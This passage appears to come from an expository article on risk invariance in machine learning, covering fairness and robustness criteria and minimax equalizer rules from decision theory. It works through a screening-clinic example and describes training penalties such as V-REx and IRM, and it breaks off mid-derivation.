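# Risk invariance: requiring a model to have equal risk across subpopulations, and when this conflicts with optimality

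## Risk, subpopulations and the demand for equal risk

A predictive model is risk-invariant when its average error is the same in every population in a set chosen in advance. The populations might be the men and the women of one town, or the patients at several hospitals that differ in how common a disease is among women. Algorithmic fairness researchers care about risk invariance because they want a model to serve different kinds of people equally well, and robustness researchers do because they want it to keep working after the population changes. Both groups use the same few quantities.

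### Loss, risk and groups

For example, an eye clinic might screen for a disease with a model that takes a photograph $x$ of a patient's retina and makes a prediction $f(x)$ of the label $y$, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The *loss* $\ell(f(x),y)$ is the penalty for one prediction. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a model that outputs a probability, common choices are the squared loss, $(f(x)-y)^2$, and the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. The *risk* is the average loss over a distribution $P$ of patients, $R_P(f)=E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$. Under 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate.

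A *group* is the set of cases that share a value of some recorded attribute, such as sex or the background of an image. At the clinic, the attribute is age. Half of the patients are over sixty (group A) and half are younger (group B). The disease affects 50% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones, so it affects 30% of all patients. Each group has its own risk, and the overall risk is the average of the group risks, weighted by group size (Williamson and Menon, 2019, *Fairness risk measures*).

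A model $f$ is *risk-invariant* over a *family of distributions* if its risk $R_Q(f)$ is the same for every distribution $Q$ in the family. The family is the set of populations on which the model's behaviour matters, and the mathematics does not determine which populations those are. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, call the choice "context-specific", meaning that it depends on which changes are likely in a given application.

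Two families are common. In a family of *mixtures*, each group keeps its composition and only the group sizes change, as when the clinic opens a branch in a retirement town. In a family of *correlation shifts*, the link between group and label gets stronger or weaker, as when new referral habits send the clinic more of the sick young and fewer of the sick old. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines this second family by holding fixed the overall frequency of each label (how common the disease is) and the distribution of inputs for each pairing of label and group (how diseased young eyes look, for instance). Only the mix of groups within each label, such as the share of the diseased who are old, can change.

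Some related criteria concern a single population. *Risk parity* requires equal risk for every group, and is usually called accuracy parity when the risk is the error rate. *Conditional risk parity* requires equal risk for every group among cases with the same true label. For example, the diseased old and the diseased young must have the same average loss, and so must the healthy old and the healthy young. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms risk parity and conditional risk parity, and also allows conditioning on a variable other than the label.

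*Separation*, or equalized odds, constrains predictions rather than losses. It requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the group given the true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Independence*, or demographic parity, requires the prediction to be independent of the group without conditioning on the true label, so the model must flag the same share of old and young patients. Hardt and colleagues object that independence rules out even a perfect predictor wherever the label correlates with the group. At the clinic, a perfect model violates independence because it flags 50% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones.

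None of these criteria requires a model to have low risk. A model that predicts "healthy" for everyone is wrong about every diseased person and right about every healthy person in both age groups. Its risk is 30% under every correlation shift, yet it is useless. A model is *optimal on a distribution* if no allowed model has lower risk there. It is *minimax-optimal* if no allowed model has lower worst-case risk over the family or over the groups. It follows that a model that is optimal on one distribution in the family and has equal risk on all of them is minimax-optimal.

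In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) aim for the *optimal risk-invariant predictor*, which has the lowest risk of any risk-invariant predictor. This definition doesn't need to specify a population on which to compare the predictors, because each one's risk is the same across the whole family of populations.

### Three reasons to want it

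One reason to demand equal risk is to keep a model's errors from falling more heavily on some groups than on others. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) counts a model as fair if its errors, as measured by the loss, fall about equally on every group, and Williamson and Menon call a model with exactly equal group risks "perfectly fair". If a screening model fails older patients more often, they bear more of its errors while others get most of the benefit. Still, a gap in average loss does not by itself establish an injustice, which takes a further argument. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, starts from the question of why group-level differences should concern us.

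Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data represent the population well but the population itself contains disparities. Groups then differ in the outcomes to be predicted, so a model that performs as well as possible for each group will generally not perform equally well for all of them.

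Another reason to require equal risk is that it makes performance guarantees portable. Makar and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived for a risk-invariant model under one distribution carries over to the others in the family. A clinic that measures an error rate of 13% can quote that rate to every town whose patients differ only in the ways the family allows. This reason is unrelated to justice between groups. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the family, such as a different camera in the next town that makes the photographs look different.

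The remaining reason to demand equal risk is that unequal risk can be evidence that a model uses a *shortcut*, an input feature that predicts the label only through its correlation with the group. For example, classifiers trained mostly on images of cows on grass failed to recognise cows on beaches. Makar and D'Amour (2022) use this standard example to introduce the problem in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*. At the clinic, suppose that an old retina looks old whether or not it is diseased. Then a model can lower its error rate by inferring the patient's age from the photograph and classifying old eyes as diseased. Makar and D'Amour study a setting in which the label and the group both affect the image, and a model could in principle recover the label's own effect. In that setting, any predictor that avoids the shortcut is risk-invariant, so a risk that varies across the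 family is evidence of a shortcut.

That inference depends heavily on the setting. Makar and D'Amour give the example of electrocardiograms, where the same heart condition looks very different in a child and in an adult. A model could have unequal risk there just because one pattern is harder to read. Equal risk also doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts, since risk is an average and very different mistakes can produce the same average.

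### What each family equalises

To see what invariance amounts to, split the risk by label and group. Let $R(z,y)$ be the average loss among members of group $z$ whose true label is $y$. Then

$$R_P(f)=\sum_y P(y)\sum_z P(z\mid y)\,R(z,y).$$

Here $P(y)$ is how common the disease is, $P(z\mid y)$ is the distribution of $z$ among the diseased (or the healthy), and $R(z,y)$ is the model's risk on cases with a given $z$ and $y$. Makar and D'Amour use this decomposition to show that separation is sufficient for invariance. The decomposition also gives the exact condition for invariance.

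A correlation shift changes only $P(z\mid y)$. Number the groups 0 and 1, and take two populations $Q$ and $Q'$ from the family. Their risks differ by

$$R_{Q'}(f)-R_Q(f)=\sum_y P(y)\,\big[Q'(1\mid y)-Q(1\mid y)\big]\,\big[R(1,y)-R(0,y)\big].$$

If $R(0,y)=R(1,y)$ for each label, the last bracket is always zero, so the risk is the same under every correlation shift. For the converse, suppose the risk is the same under every correlation shift. This must hold for two populations that differ only in the age of their diseased patients, who are all old in one and all young in the other. Only one term of the sum remains, $P(1)\,[R(1,1)-R(0,1)]$, and it must be zero. Some patients have the disease, so $P(1)$ is positive and the two conditional risks must be equal. The same argument applies to healthy patients. Invariance under every correlation shift is therefore equivalent to conditional risk parity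 given the label.

The condition is weaker if the family also holds the group sizes fixed, so that the disease can become more common among the young only by becoming rarer among the old. The change for one label then determines the change for the other, and the condition becomes $R(1,1)-R(0,1)=R(1,0)-R(0,0)$. A model that is five points worse for the young than for the old, among both the diseased and the healthy, would satisfy it.

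Enlarging the family makes the requirement stricter. If the overall frequency of the disease can also change, all four values of $R(z,y)$ must be equal, and few useful models will meet this condition. Makar and D'Amour hold the label's frequency constant for convenience, and note that without this assumption the natural requirement would be invariance of a reweighted risk.

Exact equality is rare in practice, but the size of the gap limits how much the risk can change under a correlation shift. Yi and colleagues define the *conditional spurious variation* of a model as the largest gap in conditional risk between any two groups, averaged over the labels. Anyone with group labels can estimate it from the training data. They prove that the risk on any correlation-shifted population differs from the measured training risk by at most this quantity plus the usual finite-sample estimation error.

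Mixtures of fixed groups are simpler, because each group $z$ has a fixed risk $R_z$. A mixture that gives each group weight $Q(z)$ has risk $\sum_z Q(z)R_z$; *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives this formula for two groups. Invariance over all mixtures is equivalent to risk parity, meaning that all the group risks are equal. Invariance implies parity because a single group is also a mixture, with all the weight on that group. Conversely, if the group risks are equal, every weighted average of them is the same number.

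When two groups have unequal risk, a shift in their proportions changes the overall risk by the change in one group's share times the gap between the group risks. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) extends this to any number of groups, where the change depends on the size of the shift, the spread of the group risks and whether the shift is towards groups with higher risk. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) similarly matches fairness criteria to types of shift, pairing risk parity with bias in how groups are sampled, and separation with a generalised form of label shift.

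### How much depends on the loss

With two labels and 0-1 loss, $R(z,1)$ is the share of diseased patients in group $z$ whom the model misses, and $R(z,0)$ is the share of healthy patients in the group whom it wrongly flags. If each is equal across groups, then so are the true positive and false positive rates, which is how Hardt and colleagues express equalized odds in the binary case. Conditional risk parity and separation are therefore the same condition in this setting.

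The two conditions are no longer equivalent once there are three labels, because two groups can have the same error rate but receive different wrong answers. They are also not equivalent under other losses. Suppose the model outputs probabilities and the loss is squared. Every diseased patient in group A gets a score of 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. In group B, half of the diseased patients get 0.9 and half get 0.3, for losses of 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The conditional risks are equal, but a clinic that recalls everyone with a score of at least 0.5 will recall all of the diseased patients in group A and only half of those in group B.

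Separation rules this out. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies separation, so does every yes-or-no rule that thresholds it. Separation makes the whole distribution of predictions, given the label, the same across groups, so the average of any loss, given the label, is the same too. Maity and colleagues describe conditional risk parity as a relaxation of this that requires only equal conditional means. Yi and colleagues likewise note that separation makes their own measure zero "but not vice versa". *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (2024) considers a related constraint, which requires the log loss to be equal across groups among the positive cases only. This constraint is "similar to yet distinct from" equal opportunity, which is Hardt and colleagues' restriction of equalized odds to positives.

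Makar and D'Amour, whose models output probabilities, test for equalized odds by comparing average predictions within each label. This test is weaker than separation and also differs from equal risk. In the example just given, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, so the model fails their test but satisfies conditional risk parity under squared loss.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose the clinic's model again makes yes-or-no predictions, with risk measured by error rate, and uses only lesions. In both age groups, it misses 20% of the diseased and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. It therefore satisfies separation, and its risk under every correlation shift is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%.

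The risk among the older patients, half of whom are diseased, is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. Among the younger patients it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%. Risk parity fails, and a branch in the retirement town would have an error rate closer to 15%. When the conditional risks match across groups, the gap in risk is the difference in prevalence times the difference between the error rates on positives and negatives, here 0.4 × 10 points = 4 points. The gap is zero only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the model is equally accurate on the diseased and the healthy.

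Older patients suffer more errors under this model because more of them are diseased, and diseased patients are harder to classify correctly. A diseased patient has the same chance of a miss at any age, and a healthy patient has the same chance of a false alarm. Pfohl and colleagues would attribute the difference in error rates to the label. When groups differ only in prevalence and the model does not take the group as an input, reweighting the groups to the same prevalence makes performance equal. Here, reweighting the younger patients so that half of them are diseased brings their error rate to 15%, the same as the older patients' rate. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that this kind of comparison can show equal performance for a model that fits the data badly.

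The same model violates independence, because it flags 45% of the older patients and 17% of the younger. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) traces this kind of conflict to unequal prevalence. The share flagged in a group is the false positive rate plus the prevalence times the difference between the true and false positive rates. So a model that satisfies separation can satisfy independence only if the prevalences are equal or its flags carry no information. Whether independence holds can also change while the model stays the same. If the disease spread to half of the younger patients, the share flagged among them would rise from 17% to 45%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that when prevalence shifts differently in different groups, separation still holds but demographic parity can change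 substantially.

A rival model uses age crudely, classifying every patient under sixty as healthy. Among older patients, its error rate is 10% for both the diseased and the healthy. Its error rate in the younger group is also 10%, because 10% of younger patients have the disease and it misses all of them.

| | Lesion model | Age model |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients missed, older / younger | 20% / 20% | 10% / 100% |
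| Healthy patients flagged, older / younger | 10% / 10% | 10% / 0% |
| Group risk, older / younger | 15% / 11% | 10% / 10% |
| Risk at the clinic | 13% | 10% |
| Worst risk over all mixtures | 15% | 10% |
| Worst risk over all correlation shifts | 13% | 37% |

The age model has perfect risk parity, a lower risk at the clinic and a lower worst-case risk over mixtures, but it is a terrible screening tool for anyone under sixty. If the prevalences were swapped, so that 10% of the old and 50% of the young were diseased, its error rate would rise from 10% to 30%, while the lesion model's would stay at 13%. The 37% in the table comes from the extreme case, where all of the diseased are young and all of the healthy are old.

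A model with conditional risk parity, meaning equal risks within each label, may still do badly on some combination of label and group. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Invariance* that a spurious correlation between label and group is not the reason when this happens. The lesion model does worst on diseased patients, with a risk of 20% in both age groups.

"Equal risk" has no fixed meaning until someone names the populations. If a clinic expects more old patients but the same disease rates at each age, risk parity gives it a stable error rate, and the age model would achieve this. If the clinic expects the link between age and disease to change, it needs equal risk among the diseased and equal risk among the healthy, and has to accept error rates of 15% for one group and 11% for the other.

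## Estimating a proportion: what follows when equal risk meets optimality

Even a useless model can have equal risk, so equal risk implies nothing about quality unless it is combined with some kind of optimality. Around 1950, statisticians used Abraham Wald's decision theory to work out what the combination implies. In that theory, a statistician picks a rule for turning data into an estimate or a decision, without knowing which of many possible distributions produced the data. Each rule has a risk under each distribution, and usually one rule is better than another under some distributions and worse under others. Wald's minimax criterion compares rules by their worst-case risk. Peterson (1952), in *Uniformly Best Constant Risk and Minimax Point Estimates*, credits Wald with the concepts of the risk function and the minimax estimate. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, extended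 the general theory to most of the statistical problems then in the literature.

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, two young statisticians at Berkeley, learned the theory from their officemate Charles Stein, who had studied with Wald. According to Lehmann (1993) in *Mentors and Early Collaborators*, they noticed that it had few worked examples and decided to start with a simple case, estimating a proportion.

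### A proportion estimated equally well everywhere

Suppose the eye clinic wants to know what proportion $p$ of a town has the disease. It examines a random sample of $n$ people and finds that $X$ of them have it. The loss is the squared difference between the clinic's estimate and $p$, and the risk is the average loss over all the samples the clinic could draw. The family of distributions has one member for each $p$ between 0 and 1.

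The ordinary estimate is the sample proportion, $X/n$. It is unbiased, or right on average for every $p$, and its risk is $p(1-p)/n$. The risk is highest at $p=0.5$ and falls to zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$, so the estimate is not risk-invariant. In *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, Hodges and Lehmann (1950) dropped the customary restriction to unbiased estimates and found explicit minimax estimates for several problems under squared error.

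For the proportion, Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, starts from estimates of the form $(X+a)/(n+a+b)$. These amount to adding $a$ imaginary diseased people and $b$ imaginary healthy people to the sample. The risk of such an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias:

$$R_p=\frac{np(1-p)+\big(a-(a+b)p\big)^2}{(n+a+b)^2}.$$

In the numerator, the coefficient of $p$ is $n-2a(a+b)$ and the coefficient of $p^2$ is $(a+b)^2-n$. Both are zero when $a=b=\sqrt n/2$. The estimate is then

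$$\frac{X+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n},\qquad\text{with risk}\qquad \frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt n)^2}\quad\text{for every } p.$$

With $n=100$, the clinic adds five imaginary diseased people and five imaginary healthy ones, so its estimate is $(X+5)/110$. The risk is 1/484, or about 0.00207, in every town. The ordinary estimate has a risk of 0.0025 in a town where half the people are diseased and 0.0009 in a town where 10% are. The square root of the risk gives the typical error, which is about 4.5 percentage points in every town for the constant-risk estimate. For the ordinary estimate, it is 5 points in the first town and 3 in the second. The ordinary estimate has lower risk when $p$ is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71.

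The constant-risk estimate equalizes risk by pulling every answer towards one half. In a town where half the people are diseased, the pull adds no bias, so the risk is all variance. In the town with 10% prevalence, the variance is only 0.00074, less than the ordinary estimate's, but the pull adds a squared bias of 0.00132.

Lehmann calls the result a theoretical success but "a disaster" from a practical point of view. Proportions near 0 or 1 are much easier to estimate accurately, so there is little reason to want the same risk for every proportion. The problem gets worse with more data. With a sample of 4, the constant-risk estimate is better than the sample proportion for $p$ between about 0.13 and 0.87. With a sample of 10,000, it is better only between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even at one half its risk is just 2% lower.

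Which of the two estimates has equal risk depends on the loss. Hoff points out that if the squared error is divided by $p(1-p)$, so that a given error counts for more where proportions are easy to estimate, the ordinary estimate has a risk of $1/n$ for every $p$ and is minimax.

### The minimax theorem

Statisticians call a rule with constant risk an *equalizer rule*. Hoff reserves the name for rules that are also optimal on some mixture of the distributions. The theorem is that an equalizer rule is minimax-optimal if it is optimal on one member of the family or on a mixture of members.

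To prove it, let $f$ have the same risk $c$ on every member $Q$ of the family, and let $f$ be optimal on a mixture that gives each member the weight $\pi(Q)$. Then for any other rule $g$,

$$\max_Q R_Q(g)\;\ge\;\sum_Q \pi(Q)R_Q(g)\;\ge\;\sum_Q \pi(Q)R_Q(f)\;=\;c\;=\;\max_Q R_Q(f).$$

The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as any weighted average. The second holds because $f$ is optimal on the mixture. The rest follows because $f$ has constant risk. For an infinite family, integrals replace the sums and the least upper bound replaces the maximum. The theorem also covers a model that is optimal on a single distribution, since the mixture can put all its weight on one member.

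The estimate $(X+5)/110$ is optimal for a mixture of proportions, in which $p$ varies from town to town according to a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5. This distribution is centred on one half and has a standard deviation of about 0.15. The estimate isn't optimal at any single proportion. At $p=0.3$, for example, a clinic that ignores its data and answers "0.3" has no error, and the same goes for every other value of $p$ and its matching answer. Hodges and Lehmann tried beta distributions because they could work out the optimal estimate and its risk for those, and one of them happened to give constant risk, which Lehmann puts down to "beginners' luck".

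Hoff compares the situation to a game in which an opponent picks the mixture and the statistician picks the estimate. This mixture is *least favourable*, meaning that the lowest risk the statistician can reach is no higher on any other mixture. It concentrates on towns where the proportion is hard to estimate, which is also why the estimate would suit the clinic badly. If the disease rarely affects more than a fifth of any town, the clinic would be preparing for a mixture of towns that it will never meet.

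The theorem needs more than constant risk, but a condition weaker than optimality is sufficient. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule is at least as good on every member of the family and better on some. Hoff shows that any admissible rule with constant risk is minimax. Every other rule has at least as much risk on some member of the family, so its worst-case risk is at least as high as the admissible rule's constant risk. The model that calls everyone healthy is not admissible, because its risk is 30% under every correlation shift and the lesion model's is 13%.

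The converse of the theorem is false, because a minimax rule need not have equal risk. Suppose two clinics in different towns each examine 50 people and want to estimate the difference between the proportions of people in their towns who have the disease. Hoff shows that the minimax estimate is 10/11 of the observed difference. Its risk is about 0.0083 when the two proportions add up to one and lower for all other pairs, falling to zero when nobody in either town has the disease.

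Requiring equal risk could only do harm in that problem. The worst-case risk of any rule is at least 0.0083, so a rule with constant risk would have at least that risk everywhere, including the pairs of towns where the minimax estimate is almost exact. This is *levelling down*, reaching equality by making the better-served cases worse off without helping the others. By the same argument, if any minimax rule has unequal risk, no rule with constant risk has lower risk than it on any member of the family.

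An equalizer rule can be minimax and still be a poor choice. When three or more means are estimated together from normal data with known variance, under squared error, the sample means have constant risk and are minimax. But Hoff notes that they are inadmissible. The estimators that improve on them pull the sample means towards a fixed point. The improvement fades when the true means are very far from that point, so the worst-case risk stays the same.

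### Three meanings of "optimal for the family"

In their paper on balancing data, Schrouff and colleagues state that a model that is optimal on the training distribution and risk-invariant over a family of distributions "is also optimal" for the family. They define optimality only for a single distribution, so this claim could mean several things.

It could mean that no model has a lower worst-case risk over the family, which is true by the theorem above.

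The optimality claim could also compare only risk-invariant models, and in that case it is also true. If $f$ is optimal on $P$, another risk-invariant model $g$ has at least as much risk as $f$ on $P$. Both risks are constant across the family, so $g$ has at least as much risk as $f$ on every distribution in it. Makar and colleagues claim this kind of optimality for the best predictor on the distribution where label and group are independent, and Makar and D'Amour similarly conclude that no other risk-invariant predictor can have lower risk across the family.

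The model $f$ need not be optimal on each member of the family separately, although that is probably the most natural reading. Another model may have lower risk on some of them. For example, when estimating a proportion, $(X+5)/110$ is minimax and the best of all constant-risk estimates, but the ordinary estimate has lower risk in every town with low prevalence.

Peterson distinguished these ideas in 1952. A *uniformly best* estimate has the lowest expected risk under every possible mixture, and it is preferable to any other "provided that one can be obtained". A *uniformly best constant risk* estimate needs to have the lowest risk only among constant-risk estimates. Peterson proved that every minimax estimate with constant risk meets this weaker condition.

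Schrouff and colleagues use the strong reading in at least one place, the proof of their main proposition. The proposition gives conditions under which the best model on the balanced distribution is risk-invariant and optimal for the whole family of correlation shifts. They correctly show that this model has the same risk on every member of the family as on the balanced distribution. Since it also has the lowest risk on the balanced distribution, they conclude that it has the lowest risk on every member. This doesn't follow, because they consider only their own model's risk on the other members. Another model that does worse on the balanced distribution can do much better on another member if it uses the group as a shortcut and the shortcut works there.

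### One sign and one group

For example, suppose half of the patients at a clinic have a disease, and a classifier predicts who has it from each patient's age group and a sign such as a lesion. In both age groups, the sign is present in 80% of the diseased and absent in 80% of the healthy. Among the diseased, a share $m$ are old, and among the healthy, a share $m$ are young. The rule "old means diseased, young means healthy" is therefore right with probability $m$. Age and the sign are independent given the label. Changing $m$ is a correlation shift.

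A model that follows the sign and ignores age has an error rate of 20% for every $m$. It is optimal when $m$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. When the two clues disagree, as for a young patient with a lesion, the sign is right with a probability proportional to $0.8(1-m)$ and age with a probability proportional to $0.2m$, so the sign is the better guide as long as $m$ is at most 0.8. By the same reasoning, when the clues agree, the model should follow them as long as $m$ is at least 0.2. Below that, age is wrong so often that the model should predict the opposite of what age indicates.

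| Share $m$ for whom age matches the label | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, following the sign | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate, following age | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Log loss, using only the sign | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lowest possible log loss | 0.252 | 0.447 | 0.500 | 0.447 | 0.252 |

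The sign model is optimal at $m=0.5$ and has equal risk for every $m$, so no model has a worst-case error rate below 20%. It is also the best risk-invariant model. But at $m=0.9$ it makes twice as many mistakes as a model that predicts from age alone. The example meets the conditions of the proposition by Schrouff and colleagues, because the sign is independent of age given the label, and on the balanced distribution, where $m=0.5$, age adds no information about the label beyond the sign. So the proposition holds if "optimal" means having the lowest worst-case risk or the lowest risk among risk-invariant models, but not if it means having the lowest risk on every distribution in the family.

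A team that trains and tests at $m=0.9$ would find the sign model ten percentage points less accurate than the best rule there. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on where the model will be used, because the rule that is best at $m=0.9$ errs 90% of the time at $m=0.1$. The size of the loss depends on how reliable the sign is. If the sign were right 99% of the time, the sign model would be optimal for every $m$ from 0.01 to 0.99, and no shortcut could beat it by more than one point at any $m$. Equal risk conflicts seriously with optimality on each member only when the stable evidence is weak.

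Someone who expects $m$ to be near 0.9 but isn't sure might want a compromise. Lehmann describes one that he and Hodges proposed in 1952, which minimises the risk on the expected mixture while capping the worst-case risk a little above the minimax value. The idea appealed to Lehmann, though the solutions tend to be messy.

The solution here is simple, but the trade-off is poor. Suppose $m$ can take any value and the clinic accepts a worst-case error rate of 30% instead of 20%. Its best option is to go by age in a randomly chosen one-eighth of disagreements. This lowers the error rate at $m=0.9$ from 20% to only 18.75%.

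### Changing the family or the loss

Whether the sign model is optimal depends on which values of $m$ the family contains. If $m$ stays between 0.2 and 0.8, the sign model is optimal on every member, so it is optimal for the family in all three senses. Requiring equal risk then does not increase the risk on any member.

If $m$ stays between 0.85 and 0.95, the sign model is still the best risk-invariant model, but it is no longer minimax. Its error rate is 20% on every member of the family, while a model that follows age has an error rate between 5% and 15%. The theorem does not apply because the sign model isn't optimal on any member or any mixture of members. Requiring equal risk in this family would reduce accuracy to guard against populations that had already been ruled out.

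The family might also contain only $m=0.1$ and $m=0.9$. The sign model is not optimal on either, since a model built for one of them has an error rate of 10% there. But an equal mixture of the two has $m=0.5$, where the sign model is optimal, so the sign model is minimax. A single model can't make use of age if it must be used on both populations and its inputs don't identify the population.

*Counterfactual invariance* can also reduce accuracy. It requires a prediction to stay the same when the group attribute changes and everything the attribute does not affect stays fixed. In anti-causal tasks such as this one, where the disease produces the evidence, it is stricter than risk invariance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves that the best counterfactually invariant model is not minimax in general. Such a model must ignore any feature that both the label and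 the group influence, even if the feature helps prediction in every population of interest. In one counterexample, the invariant model can only output the overall frequency of the label, and a rule that uses the ignored feature always does better. Makar and D'Amour note that the best counterfactually invariant model is minimax in the "purely spurious" case, where no feature depends on both the label and the group. The clinic's sign and age group belong to that case, provided the family is wide enough.

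Changing the loss can change the conclusion even when the family stays the same. Makar and colleagues use logistic loss, which is the log loss when a model outputs probabilities. Under this loss, the best model that uses only the sign assigns an 80% probability of disease to patients with a lesion and 20% to patients without one. Its log loss is 0.500 for every $m$, and it is optimal at $m=0.5$, so it is still minimax over the full range of $m$.

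But the sign model is now optimal only at $m=0.5$. Age reduces 0-1 loss only if it is strong enough to overturn the sign, whereas it reduces log loss whenever it carries any information, because the model can use it to adjust its confidence slightly. At $m=0.7$, the sign model has the lowest possible error rate, but a model that also uses age reduces the log loss from 0.500 to 0.447. At $m=0.3$, that same model has a log loss of 0.669, not much better than the 0.693 from giving every patient a probability of one half.

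Suppose the clinic is confident that $m$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The sign model has the lowest possible error rate in every such population, so the clinic can have equal risk without increasing its error rate. But a model that combines both clues and assumes $m=0.6$ has a lower log loss than the sign model across this range. Its log loss falls from 0.487 at $m=0.6$ to 0.435 at $m=0.8$.

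## Coloured digits and toxic comments: training with a penalty on unequal risk

The clinic in the last example knew that the lesion was a stable clue and that age was not. A team that trains a neural network on raw photographs doesn't have a list of which clues are stable. But it often has data from several populations, such as different hospitals or different years, and the unstable clues tend to vary between them. Machine learning researchers call these populations *environments*. Around 2019 and 2020, they proposed several training methods that use the differences between environments to find a model that will also work in new ones. The most direct of these methods penalises unequal risk.

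### The variance penalty

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced this method under the name V-REx. If a model has risks $R_1,\dots,R_m$ in the $m$ training environments, V-REx minimises

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)+\sum_{e=1}^m R_e .$$

With $\beta=0$, this is plain training, which minimises the total loss. A larger $\beta$ allows a higher total loss in exchange for more equal risks. Models with exactly equal risks have zero penalty whatever $\beta$ is, so only the total loss distinguishes them. With a large $\beta$, V-REx therefore searches for the model with the lowest total loss among those with equal risk in the training environments.

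*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test for such methods. It uses images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 labelled 0 and 5 to 9 labelled 1. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is then coloured red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. This has the same structure as the clinic example, with shape in place of the lesion and colour in place of age. Only $m$, the share of cases in which the shortcut matches the label, changes.

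A model that predicts from colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, and a model that predicts from shape has 25% in both. If the risk is the error rate, the V-REx objective is $0.3+0.0025\beta$ for the colour model and 0.5 for the shape model, so the shape model has the lower objective when $\beta$ is above 80. Random guessing also has equal risk in both environments, but its objective is 1 for every $\beta$.

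Switching from colour to shape increases the error rate in both training environments. If only those populations mattered, this would be worse than levelling down, because the error rate rises even in the worse-off environment. The benefit comes in other environments. In this family, a model's risk is a straight-line function of $m$, so a model with equal risk at $m = 0.8$ and $m = 0.9$ has the same risk at every other $m$, including the test environment's $m = 0.1$. The colour model's error rate is $1-m$, which is 90% in the test environment.

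Minimising the worst training risk would favour the colour model over the shape model, because its worst training error is 20% and the shape model's is 25%. By the minimax theorem, the shape model has the lowest worst-case risk once the family of environments also includes the test environment. V-REx can find the shape model without data from the test environment, but only because that environment differs from the training environments in the same way as they differ from each other.

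### The same best classifier everywhere

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a different condition, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM). They split a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM requires features for which a single $w$ is optimal in every training environment. Among the models that meet this condition, it picks the one with the lowest total risk.

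Under squared loss or log loss, the condition means that the average label, given the features, is the same in every environment. Shape meets this condition, because an image of a digit from 5 to 9 has the label 1 with probability 75% in every environment, but colour doesn't, because the label matches the colour with probability 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other. Under 0-1 loss, colour would meet the condition too, since predicting the label that matches the colour is the best colour-based rule in both training environments.

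The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\sum_e R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. If the derivative at $w=1$ is not zero, scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would lower its risk in that environment, so the model is not optimal there. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in V-REx.

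Equal risk and IRM's condition are different properties, and neither implies the other. An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows this when the environments have unequal noise. The task is to predict a number $Y$ from one of its causes, $X_1$, and one of its effects, $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction from the cause alone is $X_1$ itself in both environments, so it meets IRM's condition. But its squared-error risk equals $\sigma^2$, so the risk is twice as high in the second environment, where the label is noisier.

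The prediction $X_2$ has a risk of 1 in both environments, since it differs from $Y$ only by the noise in $X_2$. But the best prediction from the effect alone multiplies $X_2$ by 0.952 in the first environment and by 0.976 in the second, so the effect fails IRM's condition.

V-REx would do badly here if $\beta$ were large. A linear prediction $a_1X_1+a_2X_2$ has the risk

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-a_1-a_2)^2+(1-a_2)^2\big]+a_2^2 .$$

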